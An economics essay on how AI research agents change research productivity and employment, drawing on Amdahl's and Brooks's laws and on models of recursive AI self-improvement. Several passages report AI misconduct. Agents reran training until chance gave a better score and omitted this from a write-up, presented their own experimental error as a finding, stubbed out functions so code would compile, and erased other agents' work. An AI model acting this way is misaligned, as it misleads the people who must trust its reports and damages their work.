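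In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can share. The same arithmetic applies to research. If a fraction $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times as fast, the speed of the whole project rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

If a project involves 40 hours of coding and 60 hours of other work, an agent that does the coding instantly cuts the total from 100 hours to 60, making the project 1.67 times as fast. An agent that codes ten times as fast as a person gives a speedup nearly as large, 1.56 times.

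The same limit applies to better models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight working hours to speed up a model-training script, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. If such work makes up 40 percent of a project, switching to the better model speeds up the whole project by only about 22 percent.

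Amdahl's law assumes that nobody changes how the rest of the work gets done. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) instead allows a research organization to move its spending to the tasks that hold it back. For example, a company with 40 coders and 60 other researchers might handle one project at a time, with 40 days of coding and 60 days of other stages. If coding becomes instant and the coders leave, a project takes 60 days. If the coders join their colleagues instead, the other stages have 1.67 times as many people and take 36 days, provided that they speed up in proportion to staff. The project then goes 2.78 times as fast as before.

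The table extends this example to other shares of the work, using Jones's formula and treating AI as free:

| Share of work that becomes instant | Speedup if displaced staff leave | Speedup if they move to other tasks | Staff needed for the original pace |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.6 | 64% |
| 40% | 1.67 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 60% | 2.5 | 6.3 | 16% |
| 80% | 5 | 25 | 4% |

When 40 percent of the work becomes instant, a company could let nearly two thirds of its staff go and still keep its old pace. Whether it does depends on the pace it wants, not on the bottleneck alone, because a company trying to go as fast as possible has a strong reason to keep its coders and retrain them.

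The speedups depend on how badly a slow task holds up the others. The table uses a value close to the median that Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They estimated it by comparing teams of different people, so it may not carry over to AI. Demirer and colleagues found an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 for software, which implies that a slow task holds up the others more. With that value, moving the coders gives a speedup of 1.98 instead of 2.78.

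Under his main assumptions, Jones calculates that even infinitely capable AI would speed up progress only 2.25-fold if it were confined to tasks that now take a third of research spending. A tenfold speedup would require AI to take over about half of the tasks people do now, however capable it was. He expects much larger gains in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, than in fields that rely on experiments, and AI research needs a lot of both thinking and experiments.

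Researchers can also use automated coding to avoid some of their other time-consuming work. Someone who used to spend days deciding which of three designs to build can have agents build all three and compare the results. If that removes 20 of the 60 remaining hours in the first example, the speedup rises from 1.67 to 2.5. But testing three designs takes more compute than testing one, and someone has to interpret three sets of results.

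### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

The rest of the project would also shrink if AI could do it. Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, grading them by the standard it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the November 2026 round, none of six models met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 82 percent, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 percent. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

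The previous round, in October, covered 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leading models met 65 percent of the criteria (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgment. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' answers that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

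A score of 65 percent doesn't mean that AI saves 65 percent of the labor. Someone has to discover that the limit was too low before anyone can fix it, and discovering it may take nearly as long as running the experiment properly. Hong and colleagues note that Epoch would have rejected or sent back each of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it.

Checking takes even more effort when an agent hides problems with its work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a new method for improving an already trained model. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of GPU time, and the test compared their results with those of a recent human paper they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the paper's gain, after adjusting for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both reran nearly identical training runs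 until chance produced a better score, and Sol's write-up left this out. Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training still couldn't match its results, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle.

For now, AI research still needs people to turn ideas into sound experiments and to check whether the reported results are real. That may change. Anthropic's best score on Epoch's tasks rose from 65 to 82 percent in about a month, if the two rounds are comparable. Owen and Bye also stress that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

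### Brooks's law

The speedup of 2.78 assumed that a stage with 67 percent more people finishes 67 percent faster. Fred Brooks, who managed the late and over-budget development of IBM's System/360 operating system in the 1960s, found that it often does not. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he wrote that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", a rule now known as Brooks's law.

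One reason is that newcomers take up their colleagues' time. Say five engineers have ten weeks of work left, and their manager adds five more. Each newcomer needs four weeks to become useful and takes up half of an experienced engineer's time until then. The team finishes in eight weeks, so doubling its size saves only two. If the original five had just five weeks of work left, adding five more engineers would delay them by half a week.

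Communication is the other reason. A team of $n$ people contains

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

possible pairs. Five people form 10 pairs, and fifty people form 1,225. Companies avoid most of these conversations by dividing the work among small groups, but then the groups have to agree on how their parts fit together.

Brooks cited measurements by Joel Aron, an IBM manager, of programmers' output on large systems. Programmers wrote about 10,000 instructions a year when their part of the program had very few interactions with other parts, and about 1,500 when it had many. Some of this gap must come from the code itself, since a part that interacts with many others is harder to write even for someone working alone.

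Later studies disagree. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014) found that open-source developers became more productive as their projects grew. Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016) then examined 58 open-source projects with more than 30,000 contributors and found that developers became less productive. The loss was related to how quickly the network of people editing the same files grew. Neither study assigned people to teams at random, and a project's success can attract contributors, so cause and effect are hard to separate.

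Coordination costs mean that a company needs extra staff to make up for the hours lost in meetings, but they also make each additional person less valuable. In an extreme example, every member of a team spends one hour of a 40-hour week with each of the others. Twenty people then have 21 hours each for their own work, or 420 in total, and a team of 41 would have none. If agents double what each person achieves in an hour, the company needs 210 hours for the same output. Six people can supply them, because each spends only five hours in meetings and has 35 left. The team shrinks by 70 percent, whereas without coordination costs it would shrink by half.

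Real teams lose less time than this, so the effect will be smaller. It should still go in the same direction wherever large teams are inefficient, because a company that can get the same work from fewer people also needs fewer meetings. If the company wants more output instead, it may prefer many small teams with agents to a few large ones.

### Essential and accidental difficulty

Even a team with no meetings would have to work out what its program should do. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Brooks called this the essential difficulty of software. It includes specifying the design, fitting it to the organizations and other systems that will use it, and changing it when they change. The accidental difficulty is the labor of expressing the design in a form a computer can run. He thought high-level languages had already removed much of that labor.

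He then used the same reasoning as Amdahl. If accidental difficulty takes up less than nine tenths of the effort, removing all of it cannot make programmers ten times as productive. He predicted that no single technique, including the artificial intelligence of the time, would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade.

The effect on jobs depends on whether only people can handle essential difficulty. That was true in 1986, but coding agents that choose their own methods already handle some of it. Epoch's tests suggest that these agents are still worse at it than at coding, though that gap was measured in current models and doesn't follow from Brooks's distinction.

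Essential difficulty also grows when better tools lead teams to attempt larger programs, as Zepcevski described for compilers. The extra design and checking work creates jobs only to the extent that people do it.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Research can also get harder because people have already made the easier discoveries. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Charles Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) compared the pace of progress with the amount of research behind it. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research productivity, or progress per unit of effort, fell by about 7 percent a year.

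They found that research productivity had declined similarly for crop yields, medicine and the economy as a whole. They estimate that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a steady rate.

The study calculated these figures by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, so they are not headcounts, although they are often read that way. A chip company that bought expensive laboratory equipment therefore appears to have hired more researchers. AI companies spend heavily on compute, so their research effort by this measure could rise eighteenfold while their headcount rose much less.

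The chip figures also give a rough idea of how long a gain from AI might last. From 1971 to 2014 there were about 21 doublings, so each took roughly 14 percent more research than the one before. If AI suddenly made researchers ten times as productive, this growth in required research would cancel the gain after another 17 doublings. Each doubling would then need as much human labor as it did before AI, unless AI had improved further. Reaching that point would take 34 years at the old pace, but much less time if a company used the gain to go faster.

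Rising difficulty doesn't automatically lead to hiring either, because it acts like a fall in productivity in the earlier employment formula. If research becomes half as productive, jobs rise by 41 percent when the price elasticity of demand is 0.5 and fall by 29 percent when it is 1.5. Harder ideas therefore create jobs when demand is inelastic, the same condition under which better tools remove them. Someone who expects automated coding to create research jobs because demand is elastic cannot also expect harder ideas to create them, unless demand is growing for some other reason.

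Chipmakers kept paying to double the number of transistors on a chip, even as each doubling became more expensive, because the market for computers was expanding enormously and a manufacturer that fell behind Moore's law lost customers to one that kept up. AI companies are in a similar race, which makes rising difficulty more likely to increase their spending, though not necessarily their spending on people.

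### Larger teams and the burden of knowledge

Benjamin Jones argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man* (2009) that as knowledge grows, each new generation has more to learn before it can contribute. Inventors respond by studying for longer and specializing more narrowly. A narrow specialist can't complete a broad project alone, so teams grow. In his data on American inventors, age at first invention, specialization and team size all rose over time. Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi (2007) found that the average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000.

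The need for specialists increased research employment, and better instruments could not reverse that increase. A faster computer helped a chemist with her calculations, but her team still needed someone who knew statistics or optics. Growing research budgets paid for the additional specialists.

AI systems may reverse it. Jones suggests that being able to combine knowledge from many fields could give AI an essential advantage over human researchers, who each know a shrinking share of the total. A researcher who can ask an agent about optics may no longer need a colleague who knows the subject. Anthropic's interviewers already mention specialist knowledge less often when they assess candidates. AI probably weakens this historical reason for larger research teams more directly than any other, because it depends on how much one person can know.

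Teams would not necessarily disappear, since people also form them to share work and catch one another's mistakes. A generalist may also miss an agent's errors in a field she doesn't know.

### One engineer and 64 agents

Agents seem well placed to avoid the problems Brooks described. A new copy of a model has the same skills as every other copy and can read the project's instructions immediately, so it doesn't spend weeks learning from colleagues. If the copies keep making the same mistake, a manager can often correct all of them by changing one instruction.

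Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he used AI to move the 535,496 lines of code in Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner, who created Bun and works for its owner, Anthropic, used an early version of Claude Fable 5, with about 64 agents running at a time. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The AI would have cost about $165,000 at the prices customers pay.

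When Sumner first ran agents on all 1,448 files, one of them set aside everyone's unfinished changes after about two minutes. Another agent brought them back, and then a command erased uncommitted work. "They were stepping on each other!" he writes. He banned the commands responsible and split the agents into four groups of 16, each with its own copy of the code. Later, agents told to make the code compile began replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders. That stopped a few hours after he changed the instructions.

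These agents hardly needed to talk to one another, although a group of 64 contains 2,016 pairs. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating common patterns, which the agents then followed. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults, and a fourth corrected them. Coordination still took effort, since only one agent in four was writing new code, but Sumner mostly paid for it in compute instead of salaries.

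Brooks had recommended something similar for people. He adopted a proposal by Harlan Mills, another IBM manager, for teams organized like surgical teams, with one "surgeon" who designs and writes the program and nine people who support her. A project with 200 people would then need to coordinate only its 20 surgeons. In the Bun port, agents did all the supporting work and most of the surgeon's.

The project suited agents unusually well. The old program already contained the design, so almost none of Brooks's essential difficulty remained. Agents could translate most files separately and find their mistakes by running a test suite with more than a million checks. Even so, 19 known errors got through, mostly where code looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. A research project has no finished version to copy and often no test for distinguishing good results from bad ones.

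The port didn't clearly replace anyone either. Sumner says the team would never have spent a year on it, because that would have meant a year without new features or bug fixes. The realistic alternative was to keep the old code and continue fixing its bugs one at a time. The port may have made some of those future fixes unnecessary, but the team has since had plenty of work reviewing and improving the new version.

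### When teams of agents do worse

Controlled experiments show larger coordination losses on tasks that are harder to divide. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of agent team across 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, holding the amount of computing fixed. A team with a central coordinator did about 81 percent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits into independent parts. But every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent on a planning task in which each step depended on the last. Messages between agents used computing that a single agent could have applied to the problem.

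They also found that teams of agents helped little, or did harm, once a single agent could solve more than about 45 percent of the tasks. If this holds for newer models, better agents may reduce the need for agent teams, much as agents may reduce the need for human teams.

*CooperBench* (Khatua and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on more than 600 tasks in which each agent had to add a feature to the same program. The pairs succeeded about 30 percent less often than one agent that added both features itself. Agents sent vague or badly timed messages, broke their commitments and misjudged what their partners would do. Human teams have similar problems, and the agents had them despite sharing the same skills.

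The software company Cursor ran into a version of Brooks's law in its own trials, described in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026). Its agents reserved tasks in a shared file so that no two would do the same work. They often held reservations too long, and twenty agents achieved about as much as two or three. Cursor solved most of this by separating planners, which divide up the work, from workers, which each finish one assigned task. It could then run hundreds of agents on a single project.

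All three studies used models older than the one Sumner had, so their estimates of the losses are probably out of date. The pattern is more likely to last, because any group whose members know different things has to spend effort staying consistent. Agents don't have to train newcomers, but they still depend on one another's unfinished work.

Sumner and Cursor reduced these losses with little human labor. They changed the rules and the division of work, which applied to every agent at once, and did not hire a person to coordinate each group of agents. The number of people who coordinate agents need not grow in proportion to the number of agents, as the number of managers roughly does with the size of human teams.

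### Which costs create jobs

Some delays affect both people and AI agents. If a training run takes three weeks on the available computers, neither a new colleague nor a better agent can interpret its final results sooner. Such delays slow research without giving a company a reason to hire. They may even discourage hiring, since researchers who are waiting for results don't need extra help.

Coordination among people slows research and is a reason to avoid large human teams. Coordination among AI agents slows research too, but the added expense is mainly compute. As research gets harder, the total amount of work grows, and a company will give that work to either people or agents, whichever can do it more cheaply. In the past that meant people, because machines could do only a small part of research. Past growth in research employment is therefore weak evidence about a period when machines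 can do more than a small part.

Judgment and checking are the kinds of work most likely to create human jobs. If an agent's report may be inflated, as in Owen and Bye's test, every additional project needs some of a researcher's time, and a company that runs more projects needs more researchers. Human attention has already become scarce at Anthropic. The number of jobs depends on how many hours of attention each project needs, which varies widely. Sumner could supervise 64 agents because his tests caught most of their mistakes. An open-ended experiment that produces a surprising result might keep several people busy for a week.

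Automation can also remove those hours one task at a time. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch has partly automated chart-making in its own work. According to Mantell and Stewart, Epoch was still growing that month, with openings in research, design, product and media.

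## Models of AI that speeds up its own development

Economists have modeled when AI that helps build better AI would keep accelerating progress, and when that acceleration would fade. Few of these models cover jobs directly, but they all include research labor as an input, so they can help show when a company would still want more human researchers.

### The growth equation

Most of the models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technology in general. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

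$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the quality of a company's AI software, for instance how much work its models do with a given amount of compute. $L$ is research labor and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ captures duplicated effort. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent $\beta$ captures the rising difficulty of ideas. If $\beta$ is 1, each doubling of $A$ halves its percentage growth rate, unless the company adds researchers.

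The ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$ is called the returns to research effort. Each time research labor doubles, software quality can double $r$ times at a constant pace. If the researchers are human, the company has to keep hiring to get those doublings.

If AI does all the research, better software supplies the additional labor. The amount of labor is then compute $C$ times software quality, so $L = CA$ and

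$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

Suppose $r$ is 2 and $A$ doubles. The company now has twice as many automated researchers, enough to sustain two more doublings at the old pace, so the next doubling comes sooner. If $r$ is 0.5, they can sustain only half a doubling, and progress slows down. Progress therefore accelerates when $r$ is above 1. (Ord uses the letter $r$ for the whole exponent $1+\lambda-\beta$, which is above 1 in exactly the same cases. Here $r$ always means $\lambda/\beta$.)

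Ord points out that this version describes a "labor explosion" more than an intelligence explosion, because $A$ measures how many researchers the company can run, not how clever they are. It therefore models the effective workforce unusually directly.

### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three areas of AI research and found central values of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9. Across the three areas, $\lambda$ averages 1.40 and $\beta$ averages 1.01. Software improvements currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. If nothing else slowed it, fully automated research would reach ten times today's pace in about a year and a half.

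The table applies their method to other values of $r$, keeping $\beta$ at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months:

| r | Time each doubling takes, compared with the one before | Months until progress is ten times as fast |
|---:|---|---:|
| 0.7 | 23% longer | never |
| 1.0 | the same | never |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 31 |
| 1.4 | 24% shorter | 17 |
| 1.9 | 47% shorter | 9 |

The data are too uncertain to show which row applies. The 90 percent intervals for the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and the first two include values at which progress would slow down.

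The average $\lambda$, 1.40, also seems too high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes immediate progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they never duplicated one another's work. Ord and other modelers assume that $\lambda$ is at most 1. If both exponents were half as large, $r$ would not change, but the tenfold speedup would take 32 months instead of 17.

Chan and colleagues list several reasons the estimates of $r$ might be too high or too low. Compute grew rapidly over the period the data cover, and some software improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains only at large scale. Some of the progress attributed to software may therefore have needed more compute, which would make the estimates too high. They could be too low because they mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and because one brilliant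 researcher may achieve what many mediocre ones cannot. The estimates also measure research labor by the number of people publishing papers in each area, which misses contributions from neighboring fields.

### Compute as a substitute or a complement

The growth equation has no term for the experiments that researchers need to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) add compute for experiments as a second input and try to estimate its elasticity of substitution with labor. They use 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

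The first specification treats compute as the input and gives an elasticity of substitution between labor and compute of 2.58, so labor can easily replace compute. The second assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models. It gives −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so labor and experiments are nearly useless without each other.

The two results differ because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. For example, wages might double and the price of compute might fall by 90%, while the largest models come to need 100 times as much compute. Over the same period, a company might increase its compute per researcher 100-fold.

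- Measured in compute, labor has become 20 times as expensive relative to the other input, and the company has responded by using 100 times as much compute per person. That is a strong response, with an elasticity of about 1.5.
- Measured in large experiments, the price of one has risen tenfold, or fivefold relative to wages. The company still runs as many per researcher as before. It has not responded to the price at all, so the elasticity is zero.

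The outcome depends heavily on which estimate is right. If a company increases its research labor a thousandfold with no additional compute, and both inputs start out equally important, an elasticity of 2.58 gives it about 330 times as much effective research. With an elasticity of 0.5, it gets less than twice as much, and even unlimited labor could not more than double its research. Whitfill and Wu conclude that if the elasticity is below 1, automated research can set off an intelligence explosion only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible.

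They don't favor either specification, and the data are weak. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. A later estimate, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is far higher, with experiments using 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs using 10 percent.

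Researchers may also learn to do without large experiments. If they can predict a large model's behavior from a test a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many useful experiments with the same compute. Chan and colleagues note that some predictions from very small tests already work, but that small tests may become less informative as the largest models grow.

AI could also increase the supply of compute by improving chip designs or helping build more chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance of sustaining accelerating progress at about 50 percent through software improvements alone, 65 percent through better chip technology alone, and 80 percent through greater chip production alone. The two hardware loops work more slowly than the software loop, since new factories take years to build.

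### Dividing research among millions of agents

Taken literally, the growth equation gives absurd results for a sudden jump in labor. If a company went from thousands of researchers to millions and $\lambda$ were 1.40, progress would be about 16,000 times as fast and software quality would double every 12 minutes.

Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that no model should allow this. Engineers who want to double a robot factory's output have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. No number of engineers with today's tools could do that in ten minutes. He therefore adds a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Effective research is the smaller of the labor available and the "parallelization technology" for dividing the work, coordinating it and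 combining the results.

The ceiling can rise as technology improves. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of automated researchers, it never limits progress. If it rises more slowly than that supply but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later. If it rises only fast enough to allow exponential growth, automation may make growth faster without making it keep accelerating.

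Trammell thinks companies have rarely hit this ceiling because they ran short of researchers first. AI agents should raise it a lot at first because they are easier to coordinate than people. But copies of one model share its biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when additional agents mostly repeat one another's work. Cursor accidentally ran a version of this test in trials where its twenty agents achieved about as much as two or three. It fixed the problem by dividing the work better, which is an example of parallelization technology.

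### Generation time

Ord's main objection to the growth equation is that it treats improvement as continuous, when a company has to finish an improved system before that system can start work on the next one. He calls the time for one round of this loop the "generation time."

Suppose each round doubles software quality, the first takes six months, and every later round takes half as long as the one before. The rounds then take 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 months and so on. Their total never exceeds 12 months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into a year. Mathematicians call the point at which growth becomes infinite in a finite time a singularity. Ord proves that growth in rounds can reach a singularity only if the length of each round shrinks toward zero fast enough for the total time to stay finite. A fixed minimum length for each round therefore rules out a singularity, however large the improvement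 in each round.

He thinks such a minimum almost certainly exists. Some loops take seconds, such as an agent rewriting its own instructions, but they cover a small part of what makes a model better and would soon run out of improvements. Redesigning a model's initial training takes months, and a new technology for making chips can take decades. According to Chan and colleagues, a training run can last three months or more, though companies can shorten the loop by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained.

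Even with a minimum round length, progress could speed up greatly. If no round in the example could take less than three months, software quality would eventually increase 16-fold each year, compared with fourfold at the six-month pace. Ord expects a similar pattern, in which growth accelerates while automation shortens the rounds, then settles at a much faster steady rate, and finally levels off as the technology approaches some limit.

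### Tasks that resist automation

These calculations all assume that AI does the whole job. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, include tasks that AI cannot do yet. In their model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Their simulation reaches a singularity within six years when AI does all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Bottlenecks do not change this result as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

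In a simplified example, every project needs the same set of tasks, AI does its share instantly and for free, and staff move to the remaining tasks. If people do 20 percent of the tasks, the same staff can complete five times as many projects as before automation. At 10 percent they can complete ten times as many, and at 5 percent twenty times as many. Progress keeps getting faster as the human share falls, even if that share never reaches zero.

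In this example, people remain essential even when they do only 5 percent of the tasks, and hiring one more researcher then adds as many projects as hiring twenty did originally. Whether a company wants all those projects is again a question of demand. But if AI takes over the last 5 percent, an additional person adds nothing.

Automation could also stall partway. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve some parts of model training, particularly those where it can easily check whether a change worked, much faster than others. This could produce what they call a growth spurt, which ends when the slower parts limit further gains, much as Amdahl's law implies. A company would then have good reason to want people who can improve the parts that AI can't.

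Chan and colleagues caution that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or how tightly they would hold back progress.

### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues try to combine these considerations in a single test. They ask how much a better model must help with research for progress to accelerate without more people or compute. They measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

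Historically, research effort and software efficiency both roughly tripled every year, so doubling efficiency requires roughly doubling effort. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For AI's acceleration of its own development to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain must therefore be enough to double research effort, or raise it by about 15 percent per point.

They estimate that the actual figure is about 9 percent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity over roughly that period. Reaching 15 percent per point would have required a nearly twelvefold gain. Even 9 percent is probably too high, since people overestimate such gains and labor is only part of what research needs. But it is an average, and recent models probably add more per point than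 earlier ones did.

The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. The paper also cites a figure that covers more of the development process and puts efficiency growth at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would drop to about 7 percent, and the loop would pass the test. In a later METR note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

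More direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. They tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck to its continuing over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the speedup at roughly 1.3 to 3. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure.

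Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress would take roughly ten times as much effective labor. Better models come from both software and training compute, so software progress would have to speed up by more than the overall pace, perhaps two to three times. Software progress in turn depends on both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, effective labor would have to rise by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings her estimate to ten.

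If she is right, compute does not yet limit progress as much as Whitfill and Wu's second specification implies. With an elasticity of zero, extra labor could not have sped up software progress without more experiments. But her calculation assumes an elasticity of 1, so it cannot test that assumption, and her conclusion depends mostly on METR's attribution to AI.

Cotra also doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this speedup by hiring, however many people it added, because ten times as many researchers would have got in one another's way, whereas AI made the existing ones faster. Anthropic still hired rapidly, so at least so far, headcount has been able to grow even while AI labor grows much faster.

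### Millions of automated researchers

Chan and colleagues estimate that under full automation, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers if AI reached expert level and cost as much to run as it does today. They treat anything from 2 million to 200 million as possible. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and in one set of AI research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. The estimate is the first number divided by the second.

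That calculation assumes that all of OpenAI's compute for running models goes to research, but some of it has to serve customers. Expert-level AI could also take more compute to run. But even if OpenAI used only 1 percent of that compute for research, it would have the equivalent of 200,000 researchers, far more than the thousands of people it could employ.

The growth equation adds human and AI labor together. For a company with 5,000 human researchers and 20 million automated ones, doubling the human staff would increase research labor by 0.025 percent. If agents could replace people in every task, the company would have no reason to pay a person more than an equally good agent costs. In Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models, its agents cost about $22 an hour.

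However, supplying a tiny share of the labor does not by itself mean that people earn low wages. Trammell and Korinek reviewed models of a fully automated economy and found that labor's share of income falls steeply, but wages may rise or fall because total output grows so much. Human researchers also may not be interchangeable with agents. If 5,000 people supply something that 20 million agents cannot, they would be worth far more than their 0.025 percent share of the labor.

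### Which bottlenecks protect human jobs

A bottleneck protects jobs in AI research only if people supply whatever is scarce.

| What is scarce | Would more people speed up research? | Effect on jobs in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that only people can do | Yes | Protects them until AI can do the tasks |
| Time for steps that must follow one another | No | None |
| Ways to divide work among agents | Only if they find better ways or think differently from the agents | Protects a few |
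| New training data | Only if they know things that models don't | Mostly creates work for outside experts |
| Compute for experiments | Disputed | Could go either way |

The case of compute matters most, since it is the limit that companies are likeliest to hit.

Scarce compute could reduce the number of research jobs. Suppose a company can afford 100 large experiments a year, and ten people can choose and interpret them with the help of agents. An eleventh person would have nothing to run. Money spent on salaries also can't be spent on compute. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If the rest went to compute, a company that halved its research payroll could buy 25 percent more compute. That would be tempting if only compute limited its progress.

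The opposite argument is that expensive experiments make good judgment more valuable. Suppose each of the 100 experiments costs $10 million and ten lead to an improvement. A researcher whose choices raise that to eleven is worth as much as ten additional experiments, or $100 million a year. Whitfill and Wu mention choosing and designing experiments better as one way labor can replace compute.

Scarce compute also makes agents more expensive, because they run on the same chips as the experiments. If compute cost ten times as much, an agent that now costs $22 an hour would cost $220, or about $440,000 for a 2,000-hour working year. At that price, many companies would prefer a person for some of the work.

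Both arguments can be right, but the second explains high pay better than it explains high headcount. A company that can run only 100 large experiments needs a few excellent people to choose them. The extra value also goes to whoever has the best judgment, which could be an AI. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI sometimes predicted better than human experts which ideas would work. A higher price for compute would protect more jobs, but only if the price rose a lot and companies stopped making agents more efficient.

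Work that only people can do is therefore the most reliable protection for human jobs, but if AI rapidly sped up its own development, that protection would favor experienced workers over beginners. If new models arrive every few months, a company that needs human judgment needs it immediately. Training beginners would make even less sense than it does now, because AI may learn the task first. Hiring experienced people from competitors is faster, but adds no jobs in the industry.

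People can also decide to remain a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI could do from research that it actually does, since regulation or slow adoption may keep people employed. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require adequate safety measures before companies expand automated research, or limit how much capabilities may increase within a given time. If people had to understand and approve each new model before it started work on the next, human review would limit the pace of research even if agents could do all of it. A company would then have a reason to hire more reviewers, so that it could move faster within the rule. A limit on how fast capabilities may increase would not create that reason, since a company could comply with hardly any staff.
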